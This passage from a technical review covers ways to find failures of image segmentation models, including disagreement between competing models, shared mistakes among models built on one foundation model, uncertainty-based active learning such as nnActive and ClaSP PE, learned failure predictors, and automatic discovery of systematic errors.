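| Fails on 1 image in 200, independently of the target | 9,975 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Fails on 1 in 10, independently of the target | 104,500 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Fails on 1 in 200 and repeats 90% of the target's mistakes exactly | 1,000 | 500 | 4,500 |

With the weak competitor, only about one disputed image in twenty contains a failure of the target, so reviewers spend nearly all their time on the competitor's mistakes. The near copy's problem is harder to notice. Half of its disputed images contain a target failure, just as with the strong independent model, so the reviewers' hit rate looks healthy, but they never see the 4,500 failures missing from the disputed images. In practice, the rule takes the most disputed images instead of a random sample, and a weak model's mistakes are probably extreme enough to fill the top of the list.

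To avoid near copies, a team needs to know what makes two models' mistakes differ. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image classifiers with a standard ResNet-50. For each pair, they counted the test images that exactly one model classified correctly, which is the one-right, one-wrong outcome of the MAD competition. Most comparisons used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so differences in accuracy don't explain the result. The mistakes differed least between two copies of the same network with different random starting weights. They differed more with different training settings, then architectures, then training objectives, and most with different training data.

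Combining the two most different models also improved accuracy. ResNet-50 alone reached 76.5% and a version of ALIGN, a model trained on images paired with text, reached 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. CLIP, another model trained with text, did better than ResNet-50 on photographs of man-made things, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. The order of the categories is slightly uncertain, because only two models represent a different training objective, and the models with other training data often had other objectives too. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) supports the finding about training data. It compared the mistakes of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with those of another trained on a restyled version of it. The two agreed less in their mistakes than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both trained on ordinary ImageNet, though the difference was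 small on silhouettes.

The five competitors in the repair study fall in the middle of this ordering. They differed from the target in architecture or backbone, but all were trained on PASCAL VOC. A model trained on another dataset would probably expose more failures, but datasets define classes differently. If one dataset labels cushions as part of the sofa and the other does not, the two models will disagree on every sofa with a cushion. Unless someone first maps the classes onto each other, the top of the list will consist of images on which the models disagree because of these definitions.

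Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that weak models can be valuable if they were trained differently enough. Combining a classifier that had 82.9% accuracy with others that had at most 77.4% raised accuracy to as much as 86.7%. Strong competitors matter more in MAD selection, where each mistake by a weak model may take up a reviewer's time, whereas a combined classifier can ignore a weak model when that model is unsure. The 80% confidence threshold in the ImageNet competition partly filters out unsure predictions in the same way. A weak but unusual model is therefore worth trying as one competitor among several, with such a filter and a small share of the review budget.

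### Mistakes that models share

Early evidence that models often make identical mistakes came from classifiers. ImageNet-A is a collection of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. In Wang and colleagues' classifier study, VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong label to 3,149 of them (42%). Selecting images on which these two models disagree would miss all 3,149. ImageNet-A exaggerates the problem because it contains only images that fool classifiers, but those are the images a search for failures is meant to find. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen standard ImageNet networks and found that their mistakes agreed with one another more than different people's mistakes did, even when the networks had different designs.

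Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for segmentation in *Different Models, Shared Failures*. They tested five medical tasks: outlining polyps in colonoscopy images, the left ventricle in heart scans, brain tumours, and the optic cup and disc in photographs of the retina. They froze eleven public pretrained encoders and trained a small output layer on each, four times with different random seeds. They then correlated the Dice scores of each pair of models across the test cases. Depending on the task, the average correlation was 0.87 to 0.96 for pairs with the same or closely related encoders, and 0.23 to 0.68 for all other pairs.

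The researchers turned such correlations into an effective number of models. For M models whose failures have an average correlation ρ,

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

Four models have an effective size of four if ρ is 0, 1.6 if ρ is 0.5, and one if ρ is 1. Pools of four models with different encoders had average effective sizes ranging from 1.56 for polyps to 2.92 for the optic disc. When the pool consisted of the best model from each of four families, its effective size was still below two in 910 of 1,400 random splits of the test data over seven tasks.

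These figures describe whether models fail on the same cases, not whether they make the same mistakes. Two models can both fail on a blurred scan but draw quite different masks, in which case selecting by disagreement still finds the scan. Choi and colleagues therefore also measured how much the wrongly labelled pixels overlapped. On the four tasks for which they report it, the overlap, as a Dice score, was 0.34 to 0.44 higher for models on the same or closely related encoders than for other pairs. The correlation gap also persisted after they adjusted for how hard each case was. So models on one encoder tend to make the same mistakes in the same places. However, the study counted the worst third of all scores as failures, a much looser standard than the rare, severe failures that MAD selection is meant to find. Models may share those severe failures more or less often.

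Fine-tuning made such models more alike on one task, though it might be expected to do the opposite. When the researchers retrained all eleven encoders on the optic cup task, the average correlation between different encoders rose from 0.31 to 0.66 at the higher of two learning rates, and the effective size of a pool of four fell from 2.42 to 1.65. On polyps, the effective size hardly changed. The encoders may have become more alike on the optic cup task because they were now learning from the same few images and labels.

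Systems that look separate can be related through shared labels. Choi and colleagues compared two released systems for outlining abdominal organs, MRSegmentator and TotalSegmentator. Three models from the two systems had an effective size of 1.07 on CT scans and 1.27 on MRI. Both systems belong to the same family of software, and people made some of MRSegmentator's training labels with TotalSegmentator's help. A mistake in the labels can pass from one system to the other, so that both agree on it.

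*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If segmentation models follow the same pattern, disagreement between the best available models will reveal a smaller share of their failures as the models improve.

### When most systems share one foundation model

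Much recent segmentation software is based on SAM, the Segment Anything Model, or its successors SAM 2 and SAM 3. SAM outlines an object that the user marks with a click or a box, and SAM 3 also accepts a short phrase. *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation* (2026) reports that the leading models for microscopy are built on SAM, usually with further training on images of cells. A microscopy team that picks the four best tools from a leaderboard may therefore be comparing four models derived from the same network, like the near copy in the table above.

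It is less clear whether SAM 2 and SAM 3 could serve as competitors for each other. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) lists differences in user prompting, architecture, training objective and data, and the last two separated classifiers most. But *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation* describes SAM 3's training images as an addition to those of its predecessors, so the data overlap. The newer model is also not always stronger. In *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts* (2026), SAM 3 prompted with phrases did worst of three models on three of four datasets, although most differences were small.

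SAM 2 also returns outlines without class names, so comparing it with SAM 3 can miss SAM 3's main kind of error. *TAG* (2026) found that SAM 3's outlines are good and that it mostly fails by misnaming or missing whole objects. In one example, it labelled a cushion as a pillow with a mask that overlapped the correct one at an IoU of 0.93. Comparing only outlines would put this image near the bottom of the list, but if the comparison includes class names, both classes score 0 and the image moves to the top. A competitor for SAM 3 should therefore also return class names.

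Recent systems use disagreement in ways that only partly resemble MAD selection. *SAMSEM* (2026) traces metal lines in microscope images of computer chips and compares the masks of two models patch by patch. It counts the masks as agreeing on a patch if at least 60% of their pixels are identical. This standard is lenient when the lines cover little of the patch. In a 100-pixel patch, two masks of 20 pixels each meet it without overlapping at all. The system sends a patch to a person when both masks are full of specks, a sign of noise, and not simply because the masks disagree. Other systems use disagreement between several answers from one model. *BALD-SAM* (2026) uses it to choose the next prompt, and *DRA-SAM* (2026) uses it to choose which part of a drone photograph to examine at higher magnification. *DRA-SAM* also searches separately for objects that appear in none of the candidate masks,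 because comparing the masks can't reveal them.

The simplest option for a team in this position is to first run the candidate competitors on a few hundred images that already have human masks, and count how often each fails where the target fails, with the same wrong mask. Choi and colleagues recommend this kind of audit for shared failures in model pools, and most teams already have the labels for it. If every candidate repeats the target's mistakes, the team can train a competitor without the shared foundation model, preferably on different data. That network will probably be weaker, so it needs the confidence filter and the small budget described above.

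Adding several output layers to the one foundation model takes less compute but is less promising. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains why, using classifiers for satellite and aerial images. Output layers on a frozen network tend to learn nearly the same predictions, even from different starting weights, because they receive the same features, labels and training objective. The paper's method adds a training objective that rewards the layers for disagreeing on images unlike the training data. This creates disagreement, but the layers still work from the same features, so if those features don't distinguish two kinds of object, no output layer can tell them apart.

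Failure cases can also be selected without comparing models. *Towards Ground-truth-free Evaluation of Any Segmentation in Medical Images* (2024) presents EvanySeg, a model that predicts the quality of a mask from only the image and the mask, so that experts can review masks with low scores. In principle, it can flag a mistake that every segmentation model makes. But its own errors affect which masks reviewers see, and it may well give a high score to a clean outline around the wrong organ.

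## Selecting images by uncertainty, and the test against random choice

A team with only one model can select images by that model's uncertainty instead of by disagreement between models. The model is more likely to mislabel a pixel when its probabilities are spread evenly over the labels. Choosing the most uncertain examples is a standard method in active learning and requires little beyond the predictions. It is less clear whether this beats a good random choice. Large tests on 3D medical scans found no reliable advantage until January 2026, and the advantage found since then depends heavily on the dataset.

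### Entropy and BALD

Predictive entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. If p_c is the probability of class c at a pixel, then

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class is equally likely. With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. With the 21 labels of PASCAL VOC, the maximum is 3.04.

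A pixel can have high entropy because it is ambiguous to anyone, as at the blurred edge of an organ, or because the training data contained nothing like it. A label should help the model in the second case but does little in the first. BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) tries to separate these cases by comparing K randomly varied predictions from one model. The variation can come from noise in the network or from training several copies on different parts of the data.

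$$\text{BALD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p^{(k)}\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H\!\left(p^{(k)}\right)$$

BALD is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For example, a pixel with two possible classes might have four predictions. If all four are 0.5 and 0.5, both terms equal 0.69 and BALD is 0. If two predictions are 0.9 and 0.1 and the other two are 0.1 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and 0.5, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, so BALD is 0.37. The two pixels rank equally by the entropy of the average, but the second ranks higher by BALD.

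### From pixels to images and patches

Annotators usually label whole images or regions, so a selection rule has to turn pixel scores into one score per image or region. Averaging them is simplest but can hide a small object. Suppose two images of 100 × 100 pixels each have an entropy of 0.01 everywhere except in one area. In image 1, that area is a distant pedestrian, 5 pixels wide and 10 tall, on which the model is completely unsure (entropy 0.69). In image 2, it is a five-pixel band of mild uncertainty (0.3) along the edge of a correctly labelled 60 × 60 pixel object.

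| | Uncertain pixels | Average over the whole image | Average over a 10 × 10 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, pedestrian | 50 at 0.69 | 0.013 | 0.35 |
| Image 2, object edge | 1,200 at 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.16 |

The harmless edge scores more than three times as high as the pedestrian when uncertainty is averaged over the whole image, but the pedestrian ranks first when it is averaged over patches. Ranking images by their highest pixel score would also put the pedestrian first, but a single odd pixel could then determine an image's rank. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) warn in *Diffusion-Driven Two-Stage Active Learning for Low-Budget Semantic Segmentation* that noise and very rare patterns can be highly uncertain while contributing little to the model.

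For this reason, recent work on 3D scans selects patches instead of whole scans. Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025), in *nnActive*, average the scores of all voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels) over a patch of the size annotators will label. Halving each side of the patch cuts the labelled volume to an eighth, and they found no significant loss for the uncertainty methods relative to random choice. Selecting smaller patches also takes more computation, since one kidney scan contains about 188,000 possible patches but only about 500 possible slices.

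### What the highest scores miss

Taking the images or patches with the highest scores often yields near-duplicates. Each patch is scored independently, and if one view of the liver is uncertain, the neighbouring views are too, so the whole budget may go to what is nearly one example. The problem is worst when the budget is small. Lüth and colleagues' smallest budget on AMOS, a dataset of abdominal scans with 15 labelled organs, was 200 patches. With that budget, selection by entropy reached a Dice score of 39.2%, BALD 34.1% and plain random choice 36.4%. A random baseline that favours organs over background reached 71.1%.

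Large classes and boundaries can also dominate the selection, because uncertainty tends to be high along edges and large organs have long edges. On AMOS, the uncertainty methods sometimes selected so many patches from certain organs that the resulting networks missed the adrenal glands entirely, scoring 0 on them. Whether this focus is a fault depends on the task. On the Hippocampus dataset, where the hard part is finding the border between two parts of one structure, selecting the most uncertain patches worked well.

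Finally, confident errors get low entropy scores. If a model labels a horse as a cow with a probability of 0.98, the entropy is 0.10. An ordinary edge pixel with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, although its label may be correct. The photograph of the horse therefore ranks below many good predictions. BALD finds such an error only if the predictions it compares differ. In nnActive, they come from five copies of one network, each trained on four fifths of the labelled data, so any two copies share three quarters of their training examples. If the shared examples lead the copies to label brown animals in fields as cows, all five will confidently make the same mistake. This fits Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' finding that copies of one network make especially similar mistakes.

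### Testing against a fair random baseline

A team can't easily check whether active learning saves it work, because comparing two selection methods on its own task would require two sets of labels, and the extra labeling could cancel the savings. It therefore has to rely on published tests. Lüth and colleagues found weaknesses in the tests for 3D medical images and designed nnActive to avoid them.

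| Weakness in earlier tests | Why it misleads | What nnActive does |
|---|---|---|
| Few datasets, usually one labelling budget | A method may win only under those conditions | Uses four datasets with three budgets each |
| Training that wastes partial labels, often with 2D networks | The model loses the surrounding scan and gets less from each label | Trains 3D networks and computes the loss only on labelled voxels |
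| A plain random baseline | Most of a scan is background, so random patches are often empty | Adds random baselines that favour organs and tumours |
| Cost measured in voxels alone | Background takes almost no time to label | Also relates the Dice score to the amount of labelled foreground |

Of the eight earlier studies compared, only one had adapted its random baseline to 3D scans, and it concluded that active learning did not reliably beat the better baselines.

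The stronger of nnActive's two new baselines, Random 66% FG (for foreground), picks about a third of its patches at random. The rest are centred, in equal numbers, on a randomly chosen foreground class or on the border of one. This imitates a person who scrolls through a scan to find a kidney and marks its surroundings for labelling. That takes little effort because organs are easy to find, but failures of a strong model are much harder to find, so this baseline has no exact counterpart in the search for failures. The repair study's web search for class names had a partly similar effect, since even a random draw from its pool would contain many relevant objects.

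For each dataset and budget, the researchers chose the first fifth of the patches mostly at random, with every class present in at least two of them. Each of the four rounds that followed added another fifth. After each round, the researchers trained five new networks from scratch with nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures itself for a medical dataset. They repeated everything with four random seeds, which took more than 7,500 training runs, including additional experiments.

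All five uncertainty methods beat plain random choice overall, but none reliably beat Random 66% FG. Predictive entropy did best, and it was the only method that beat this baseline slightly more often than it lost to it. Results varied by dataset. With 1,000 labelled patches, selection by entropy reached a Dice score of 62.1% on AMOS, compared with 80.7% for Random 66% FG. On KiTS, a dataset of kidneys, tumours and cysts, entropy scored higher, with 65.4% compared with 51.7% for the baseline.

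The result on KiTS shows why labelling mostly foreground can fail. The networks trained on the random baselines' patches learned what kidneys look like but saw too little of the varied background, so they marked kidney tissue where there was none. The uncertainty methods selected those confusing background areas, which a network needs to see to learn what is not kidney.

To compare labelling effort, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's progress:

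$$y(t) = y_{\text{full}} - (y_{\text{full}} - y_0)\,e^{-\gamma (t - t_0)}$$

Here t is the share of foreground voxels that people have labelled, y₀ is the Dice score after the starting set (at t₀), and y_full is the score after training on all the labels. A larger γ means the method approaches the full score with less foreground. Plain random choice often looks good by this measure because it selects so little foreground, so the researchers advise against using γ without the Dice scores. Entropy had the worst γ overall, and its gains probably took the most work per patch.

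They advised practitioners that a good random strategy may be enough in many cases, especially since it doesn't require retraining the networks after every round. Smaller rounds and longer training both improved the uncertainty methods but took more computation. To check whether longer training improved the selection itself, they trained networks for 500 epochs (units of training length) on patches chosen by networks trained for 200 epochs, and compared them with networks trained for 500 epochs throughout. Letting the better-trained networks choose the patches added 0.2 to 2.3 points of Dice. Selection therefore improves somewhat as the model does, although these networks were still learning from a small share of the labels.

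### ClaSP PE, step by step

Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2026), in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, changed selection by entropy in two ways, aimed at the near-duplicates and the neglected classes. Their method, ClaSP PE (Class-stratified Scheduled Power Predictive Entropy), repeats these steps in each round:

1. The current networks predict every voxel of the unlabelled scans, and the method computes the entropy at each voxel.
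2. For each foreground class c, it multiplies the entropy by the predicted probability of that class, giving one score map per class in addition to the ordinary entropy map.
3. It averages each map over the candidate patches, then adds random noise to the logarithm of each average.
4. It fills 66% of the round's budget with the highest-scoring patches for each class, in equal numbers, and the rest with the highest-scoring patches on the ordinary map. Patches must not overlap.
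5. People label the patches, the networks train again from scratch on everything labelled so far, and the noise shrinks for the next round.

The second step separates voxels that have the same entropy. Suppose a voxel has probabilities of 0.5 for background, 0.4 for kidney and 0.1 for tumour, and another has the same values with kidney and tumour exchanged. The entropy is 0.94 in both cases. The first voxel scores 0.38 on the kidney map and 0.09 on the tumour map, while the second scores 0.09 and 0.38, so the first now ranks higher for kidney and the second ranks higher for tumour.

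The noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, which has a convenient effect. If one patch has r times the score of another, it ranks ahead of it with probability

$$\frac{r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 100^{\,t/T}$$

where t runs from 0 in the first selection to T in the last. With four selections, β is 1, 4.6, 21.5 and 100. A patch whose score is 10% higher than another's therefore comes out ahead 52% of the time in the first selection, then 61%, 89% and almost always. The early choices are close to a draw weighted by uncertainty, which spreads them out, and the last ones nearly follow the ranking. This matches what nnActive had found, that noisy selection was safer with small budgets and strict ranking better with large ones.

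Tests of the separate parts suggest that balancing the classes produced most of the improvement. On AMOS with 1,000 patches, entropy alone reached 62.1%. Balancing a third of the budget raised this to 71.5%, and balancing two thirds to 78.5%. Adding the shrinking noise and raising γ from 10 to 20 brought it to 79.5%. On KiTS with the same budget, the noise lowered the score by 1.5 points, so its main benefit is less labelling work.

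Balancing the classes doesn't solve the problem of confident errors. If the model misses a sheep and gives "sheep" a probability of 0.01 across the whole animal, the sheep map is almost empty there. Lüth and colleagues similarly warn that class-balanced selection becomes less effective when the initial segmentation is poor. The method also needs a large enough budget. With 200 patches in total, each round selects 40, and the rounding in the published pseudocode gives KiTS eight patches for each of its three classes but AMOS only one for each of its fifteen organs.

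### How large the gains were

The ClaSP PE study used the same four datasets and three budgets with two patch sizes. This made 24 settings, each run with four seeds, and took over 1,000 training runs. The table shows the final Dice scores in percent. Each dataset's row is an average over six settings, calculated from the study's detailed results.

| Dataset | Random | Random 66% FG | Entropy | ClaSP PE |
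|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (3 heart structures) | 78.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| AMOS (15 abdominal organs) | 38.5 | 67.7 | 44.3 | 60.1 |
| Hippocampus (2 parts) | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| KiTS (kidney, tumour, cyst) | 41.3 | 43.7 | 51.9 | 57.4 |
| All 24 settings | 61.7 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 72.8 |

ClaSP PE beat plain random choice by 11.2 points and Random 66% FG by 1.7. The 1.7-point lead averages a gain of 13.6 on KiTS, a loss of 7.6 on AMOS, and almost no difference on the other two datasets. Without KiTS, ClaSP PE would trail Random 66% FG by 2.3 points, and without AMOS it would lead by 4.8. It had the higher score in 18 of the 24 settings, but many of these leads, especially on ACDC and Hippocampus, are smaller than the variation between seeds. The results support the researchers' ranking of ClaSP PE as first overall, but a team can't expect the average gain on its own data.

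ClaSP PE's deficit against the baseline on AMOS shrinks as the model improves. With the larger patches, it trailed by 11.3 points at 200 patches and 1.2 at 1,000, then led by 0.6 at 2,500. Training for 500 epochs instead of 200 cut the gap at 200 patches to 3.7 points and closed the gap at 1,000. The researchers traced most of the gap at 200 patches to the two adrenal glands, which ClaSP PE selected less often than the baseline did.

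A method can also do well only because it was tested on the datasets used to develop it. The researchers therefore tested ClaSP PE on four new datasets and set the patch size and budget by written rules instead of tuning them. The last column gives the score after training on all labels.

| Dataset | Random | Random 66% FG | Entropy | ClaSP PE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiTS (liver, liver tumour) | 52.4 | 50.1 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 77.3 |
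| WORD (16 organs) | 78.0 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| Tooth Fairy 2 (42 dental structures) | 64.3 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| MAMA MIA (breast lesions) | 58.2 | 45.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 71.0 |

These results support selection by uncertainty in general more than they support ClaSP PE's additions. Both uncertainty methods beat both random baselines on all four datasets, by more than 10 points on LiTS and by less than 1 on WORD, but plain entropy was slightly ahead of ClaSP PE on WORD and Tooth Fairy 2. The advantage on breast lesions was large even though people labelled only 0.09% of the voxels. Random 66% FG did 13 points worse there than plain random choice, probably for the same reason as on KiTS, so neither random baseline is always the stronger one.

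The full evaluation took about 20,000 GPU hours, and a team using the method would have to train five networks in every round. All the scores are averages of Dice, so they are weak evidence of whether the method improves the segmentation of a tumour's edges.

### Choosing images that cover the pool

Another way to avoid near-duplicates is to choose images that together represent the pool. A pretrained foundation model turns each image, or each pixel, into a list of numbers called features, so that similar content gets similar numbers. Kim and colleagues use a measure of coverage, for a set L of labelled pixels and a set U of unlabelled ones:

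$$C(L) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} \max_{x' \in L} k(x, x'), \qquad k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_x - z_{x'} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The features of x are z, and k is close to 1 for similar pixels and close to 0 for very different ones. The rule adds whichever pixel raises C most. If it is applied to ten whole images, nine similar highway scenes and one snowy street, choosing a highway scene first raises C to about 0.9. A second highway scene would add almost nothing and the snowy street would add 0.1, so the rule chooses the street next. In a pool with hundreds of common kinds of scene, however, the rule may not choose a rare kind for a long time.

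Kim and colleagues say that coverage alone tends to miss informative pixels near object boundaries, so their method for 2D images combines it with uncertainty. The method uses features from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. It first chooses a few representative pixels in each image, then narrows these to a varied set across all images. From that set it takes the pixels with the highest uncertainty, measured as the sum of entropy and a BALD-like score that compares predictions from differently noised features. After ten rounds, only one pixel per image on average is labelled. The researchers report clear gains on four datasets, including Cityscapes, over earlier methods and over coverage or uncertainty alone.

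The order of the two steps suits a model that has hardly learned anything, because its uncertainty isn't yet reliable, but an experiment on object detection suggests that this advantage fades. Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, chose the first 50 images by grouping the features of a foundation model, and chose later images by how much the detector's predictions changed when the image was altered. They measured performance by mAP50, which counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. On a set of aerial photographs, the detector scored 43.8% after the first round, against 37.2% with a random start. After four more rounds the scores were 56.9% and 56.4%, and results varied between runs by 6 points or more. On photographs from aquariums the lead shrank from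 3.9 points to 1.2.

Selection by coverage can find errors that the target model makes with confidence, because it doesn't depend on that model's probabilities. It may choose a photograph of a horse that the target model confidently classifies as a cow, because few similar photographs have labels. But if the horse's features are close to those of labelled cows, the rule treats the photograph as already covered. The rule is therefore most likely to miss errors between classes that have similar features in the foundation model.

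### Learning to predict failures

Instead of using the target's uncertainty, a team can train a second model to predict when the target will fail. EvanySeg, described above, assesses a finished mask. *Context Matters* (Gehad, Zerefa and colleagues, August 2026) tests a failure predictor for a model that segments in context. Such a model takes a new image and a few example images with masks, and outlines the same structure in the new image without retraining. The predictor is a classifier that receives only the features of the new image and the examples, and predicts whether the IoU of the resulting mask will fall below a threshold.

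To make training data, the researchers ran the segmentation model on each image with 240 randomly chosen sets of 1 to 32 examples and checked each result against the human mask. They trained a separate classifier for each of four tasks and tested it on images it had not trained on. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

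| Task | Failure means IoU below | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Heart ultrasound | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| White blood cells | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Thigh bone in X-rays | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Pelvis in X-rays | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The failure threshold for each task is its median IoU, so half of all results count as failures. Many of these masks would satisfy a reviewer, such as a thigh bone mask with an IoU of 0.91. The AUROC also pools example sets of different sizes. Masks improve when the model has more examples, so a classifier could beat chance from the set size alone. This probably explains much of the result for the pelvis, where the pooled AUROC was 0.71 but the AUROC at each fixed size was near chance. The thigh bone result is much more encouraging, as the AUROC at a fixed size rose from 0.60 with one example to 0.92 with 32.

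A rough calculation shows what such values would mean for rare failures. If the pool of a million images contains 5,000 failures, and the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, the 10,000 highest-scoring images would include about 600 failures at an AUROC of 0.80 and about 260 at 0.69. A random 10,000 would include about 50. Reviewers would need 19 hours to screen 10,000 images at the repair study's 7 seconds per image. A mediocre predictor can therefore be worth using, although at least 94% of the images it selects would be false alarms. These figures would hold only if the classifier separated severe, rare failures as well as it separated results above and below the median, which the experiment didn't test.

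Such a predictor is also hard to train for a strong model, because it needs examples of failures. If the model fails on one image in 200, 2,000 labelled images contain about ten failures. A team could lower its standard for failure to get more examples, but the predictor would learn mainly from small boundary errors.

### When the model is already strong

These selection experiments mostly start from few labels, so they don't establish how well uncertainty works for a model that is already strong. In nnActive's medium setting for KiTS, the networks began with a Dice score of about 47%, and training on all labels gave 71%. Nearly any sensible labels would help such a network. In a repair study, the model has already trained on all the benchmark's labels, and it may be uncertain about some of its remaining errors and confident in others.

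The researchers also retrained the networks from scratch in every round, whereas a repair normally fine-tunes an existing model. They did so because earlier work had found that fine-tuning gave worse results in active learning. They measured success by the average Dice score on ordinary test images, which rare failures hardly affect.

Some evidence favours uncertainty selection for strong models. Its results against the random baselines improved with larger budgets and longer training, and better-trained networks chose more useful patches. But in the repair study's single comparison, high-entropy images helped a strong model less than disputed ones did.

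A team can use labels it already has to test how well uncertainty finds failures. It can run the target model on a few thousand labelled images not used in training, rank them by uncertainty, and see where the failures fall. If 30 of 50 failures are in the most uncertain tenth, reviewing that tenth finds six times as many as reviewing a random tenth. Failures in the lower half of the ranking are confident errors. If there are many, the team should choose some of the images for review by looking for disagreement between the target model and a differently trained one.

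## Finding systematic errors that share a cause

Selection by disagreement and selection by uncertainty both pick images individually. After screening, a team may have found 100 of the 5,000 failures in a pool, but the list doesn't show how to find the rest. Suppose the model labels a car as a boat in one photograph. The camera may have been above the car, the street may have been wet, or the car may have had an unusual colour. More photographs of cars from above would help only if the viewpoint caused the error, and one image isn't enough to determine that. If ten other failures also show cars from above, on dry streets and in various colours, the viewpoint is the likely cause. The class and size limits in MAD selection make the selected images cover different objects, but they don't show what the failures have in common.

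A systematic error is a set of failures that share a recognisable cause, such as cars seen from above. Once a team can describe the cause, it can search for more images that match the description, label some for fine-tuning and keep the rest to test the repair. In the repair study, ten labelled car photographs seemed to improve the model on unusual views of cars. Nobody had defined this group beforehand, so the study had no new images from it on which to measure the improvement.

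The name is also a claim about the model, and it can be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, test such claims by comparing two accuracies:

$$\text{Gap} = \text{accuracy on all images of the class} - \text{accuracy on those that fit the description}$$

In the main analysis, a description counts as correct if the model performs more than 20 percentage points worse on the described group than it does overall. If a model finds 70% of all stop signs but only 33% of those in snow, the gap is 37 points, so "stop signs in snow" describes a real weakness. If it also finds 70% of the signs in snow, the description is wrong, and a team that photographs snowy streets because of it wastes money.

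### Grouping errors automatically

Research papers call these groups "slices". Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method for finding them that later work builds on or competes with. One of their examples is a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Such classifiers have learned to look for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. They can score well on average and still miss collapsed lungs without a drain. Domino looks for such groups in three steps:

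1. **Embed.** A model trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP, computes features for each image, here called its embedding. A phrase that describes the image gets a similar embedding.
2. **Group.** A statistical model sorts the images into groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction.
3. **Describe.** For each group, Domino averages the embeddings, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands. Without the subtraction, every group of banana photographs might get the description "banana".

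The grouping step chooses the groups that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where S_j is a group, z_i is the embedding of image i, y_i is its true label and ŷ_i is the model's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the errors count compared with the content. Suppose an X-ray of a collapsed lung fits the content of group A with a weight of 0.6 and that of group B with 0.4, and the classifier wrongly calls it healthy. "Healthy" makes up 10% of the predictions in A and 90% in B, and the groups are otherwise alike. If γ is 0, the X-ray belongs to A with a probability of 0.6. If γ is 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so it belongs to B with a probability of 0.86. A larger γ gathers more errors into one group but allows the images in it to look less alike.

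To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with a known weak group by making one kind of image rare in the training data, tying the label to something irrelevant, or giving one kind of image wrong labels. Domino found the group in only 36% of the cases, though that was 12 points more than earlier methods. When the label was tied to something irrelevant, as with the chest drains, sorting natural images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's grouping step. The researchers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security, and that teams still need ordinary tests on representative labelled images.

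Domino also needs a true label for every image, so it can't search an unlabelled pool. A reviewer's verdict of "good" or "bad" could replace the label, but the groups would then cover only images that people had already screened.

### Unlabelled street scenes

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, dealt with the missing labels by letting other models judge the predictions. They studied two networks trained on street scenes from BDD, a North American driving dataset. For a class such as "person", the method works as follows:

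1. It cuts out a rectangular patch around each region that the target model labelled as a person.
2. An object detector that accepts class names, GroundingDINO or Owl-ViT, looks for a person in the patch. If it finds none, the patch counts as an error.
3. For each error, the method finds the three most similar errors by CLIP embedding, and a captioning model describes all four patches.
4. It adds two similarities, one between the patch's caption and the neighbouring images and one between the captions, and subtracts the similarity between the patch's caption and the idea of a person. If the total is at least 0.35, the error counts as systematic.

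With made-up values, a patch of snow whose neighbours also show snow might score 0.28 + 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.88 and pass, while a blurred patch with unrelated neighbours might score 0.20 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.30 and fail.

The method showed that both networks repeatedly labelled snow and parts of cars as people, and car and metal parts as bicycles. A team can respond by collecting street scenes with heaps of snow and no pedestrians. Human evaluators agreed with 68% to 95% of the method's conclusions about the BDD patches, depending on the network, class and detector. The preceding step is less reliable, since the detectors classified only 49% to 75% of patches correctly across the two datasets.

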